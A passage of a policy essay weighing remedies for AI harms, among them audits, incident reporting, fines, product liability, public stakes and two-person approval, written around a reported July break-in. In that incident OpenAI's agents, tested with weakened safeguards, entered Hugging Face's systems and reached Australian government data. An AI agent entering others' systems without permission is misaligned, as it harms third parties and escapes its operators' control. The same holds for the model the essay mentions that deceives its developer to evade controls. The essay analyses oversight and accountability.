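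Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports the suspicion that large developers favour such standards because smaller rivals can't afford to meet them. A start-up with 40 employees would struggle to pay for the same audits as Google. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California's law reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

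Illinois lawmakers turned to audits in the bill SB 315. An audit is useful only if the auditor can choose what to examine, but in the METR and Redwood study, OpenAI chose which week they examined. Financial auditing has a worse history. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, an energy company it audited, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients and set up a board to inspect auditors. The accord has no equivalent board.

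### Duties to report

The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is the best argument for compulsory disclosure. But California already had a disclosure law, SB 53, at the time of the break-in, and it may not have required a report. Hugging Face lost some data but nobody was hurt, and the law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

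The drafters presumably wanted to spare officials a flood of trivial reports. But a harmless break-in can show that a worse one is likely, which is why airlines report near misses. A legislature could require companies to report any case in which their agents enter someone else's system without permission, however small the damage. During an incident, engineers could apply that test much more easily than they could guess whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

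The EU AI Act requires companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that the Act may not cover the model that carried out most of the July break-in. OpenAI used that model only internally, and most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The European Commission could not fine such companies until 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in.

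### Fines and damages

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company saves by taking the risk. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves $50 million and the chance of anyone finding out is one in three, roughly the share of OpenAI's incidents that became public. The fine then has to exceed $150 million before obeying the law is cheaper. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall far short unless there were many violations. The European maximum would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

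Europe may be afraid to enforce its rules against the largest AI companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) observes that the European Union leads in digital regulation but depends on foreign companies for most of its AI infrastructure, and asks whether a democracy can govern technology whose main parts lie outside its control. The Commission has fined American technology firms heavily before, and they kept selling in Europe, but fining a company that runs a government's cloud is harder than fining a search engine.

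Unlike fines, product liability gives the harmed person a claim. From 9 December 2026 a new EU directive treats software as a product, so people can claim for harm from a defect without proving that anyone was careless. It also lets a court presume the defect if the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. This would help someone in Michelle Davison's position if the directive covered her kind of loss, but it mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, and a wrongly withheld benefit is none of these. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it either.

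In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley have proposed something similar, a bill that would classify AI systems as products so that existing product liability principles apply to them. This works well for a customer harmed by a chatbot, but it fits the break-in less easily because OpenAI was still testing the model and had not sold it to anyone.

### Rivals and shareholders

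The European Commission is already opening Android phones to rival AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act, and WhatsApp under ordinary competition law. That gives customers some power over the companies they use. But Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that attacked it, so it could not have protected itself by switching to another developer's product. Competition would have helped only if the fear of losing other customers had made OpenAI more careful. Competition is also usually what makes companies hurry, and it might have made OpenAI hurry too. Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

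Public ownership is a more radical idea. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in November, has voiced support for a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies. Such a stake would share the profits widely, which would partly address the worry about people who own nothing in an automated economy. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable".

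A serious problem is that the government would profit from the companies it has to restrain. If it fined a company $1 billion and owned half of it, its shares would lose about $500 million, so a finance minister might prefer a smaller fine. Governments already have interests of this kind without owning shares, and they do not always give way to them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI even though investment in AI, about half of it in Anthropic and OpenAI, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That is some evidence against the bleakest version of Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, though California still has millions of other taxpayers.

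OpenAI's structure is another reason for doubt. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the company's board and has a duty to put its mission ahead of profit. It is now one of the two named defendants in California's suit. Control by an owner with public aims did not prevent the break-in, and a government department with a seat on the board might not have learned of the warnings any earlier than the Foundation did.

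### Rules that require several people

American crews who launch nuclear missiles work in pairs, so that no single officer can fire one. A similar rule for grave uses of AI could require several people to approve an order to a fleet of armed drones, or a change to whose instructions military software obeys. This remedy best suits the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, because it restores a little of people's ability to refuse orders, which automation removes. But the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and an AI rule that exempted the head of state in the same way would not stop an executive coup.

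The EU AI Act contains a small version of this idea. When software identifies a person from a face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments may exempt the police and border guards where they consider the rule disproportionate. Angela Lipps's case suggests why the checks should be separate. A second officer who sees only the computer's suggestion and a colleague's signature will probably sign too.

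Nobody approved the attack on Hugging Face, so a second person would have had no order to refuse. But the hacking tests with weakened safeguards were approved, as was their restart in July. If OpenAI had required two named people to sign for the restart, at least one of them might have asked what the team in May had seen.

### What the elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, with majorities that The Business Times calls sizeable. The newspaper says Elon Musk had spent almost half a billion dollars supporting Republican candidates, which shows that spending very large sums does not guarantee political power. A month later the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party thinks AI is developing so fast that action is needed.

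Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a safety board in the Commerce Department that would see models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet-level office for AI, and Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax large companies to help workers who lose their jobs. But bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need another partner. Hawley will also lose his subcommittee chair to a Democrat, who can decide whether to continue the investigation of OpenAI.

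President Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 members of the House and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach him. So a bill that only Democrats support will almost certainly fail, whatever voters wanted in November.

The best chance of enacting AI rules is perhaps to attach them to a bill that Republicans also need. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill in January 2021. He had objected partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. A product liability bill might attract similar support, since it already has a Republican sponsor and needs no new agency. A new regulator or a public stake in AI companies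 looks much less likely before 2029.

### Blame and borders

Several of these remedies work even if no individual did anything wrong. Product liability requires a defect and a loss, and a fine on a company requires a breach, but neither requires an engineer to be at fault. Under disclosure rules, the company has to report what happened whether or not anyone is to blame. Rules that require several signatures depend more on individuals, but the signatories are known in advance, so no one has to search for them afterwards.

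None of these remedies deals well with gradual disempowerment. A company that lawfully replaces its accountants has no incident to report and no defect to pay for. A public stake in AI companies could replace people's lost wages, but not their lost influence.

People outside the country or bloc that passes a law mostly benefit from it by accident. The EU can fine an American company that sells models in Europe, but the money goes into the EU's budget, and a Brazilian harmed by the same model gets nothing. The new directive helps only Europeans, by letting them sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or representative in Europe. Developers can also keep a dangerous model off the European market while testing it on computers connected to the rest of the world.

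The jurisdiction with the most power to protect outsiders is the one where the developer has its offices and staff. California's and LASST's complaints both mention the Australian government data that OpenAI's agents reached in June. An order from a San Francisco judge that kept the agents out of other people's computers would protect Australians as well as Californians. But only Californians elect the attorney general who asked for that order, and he could settle the case without consulting the Australian government.
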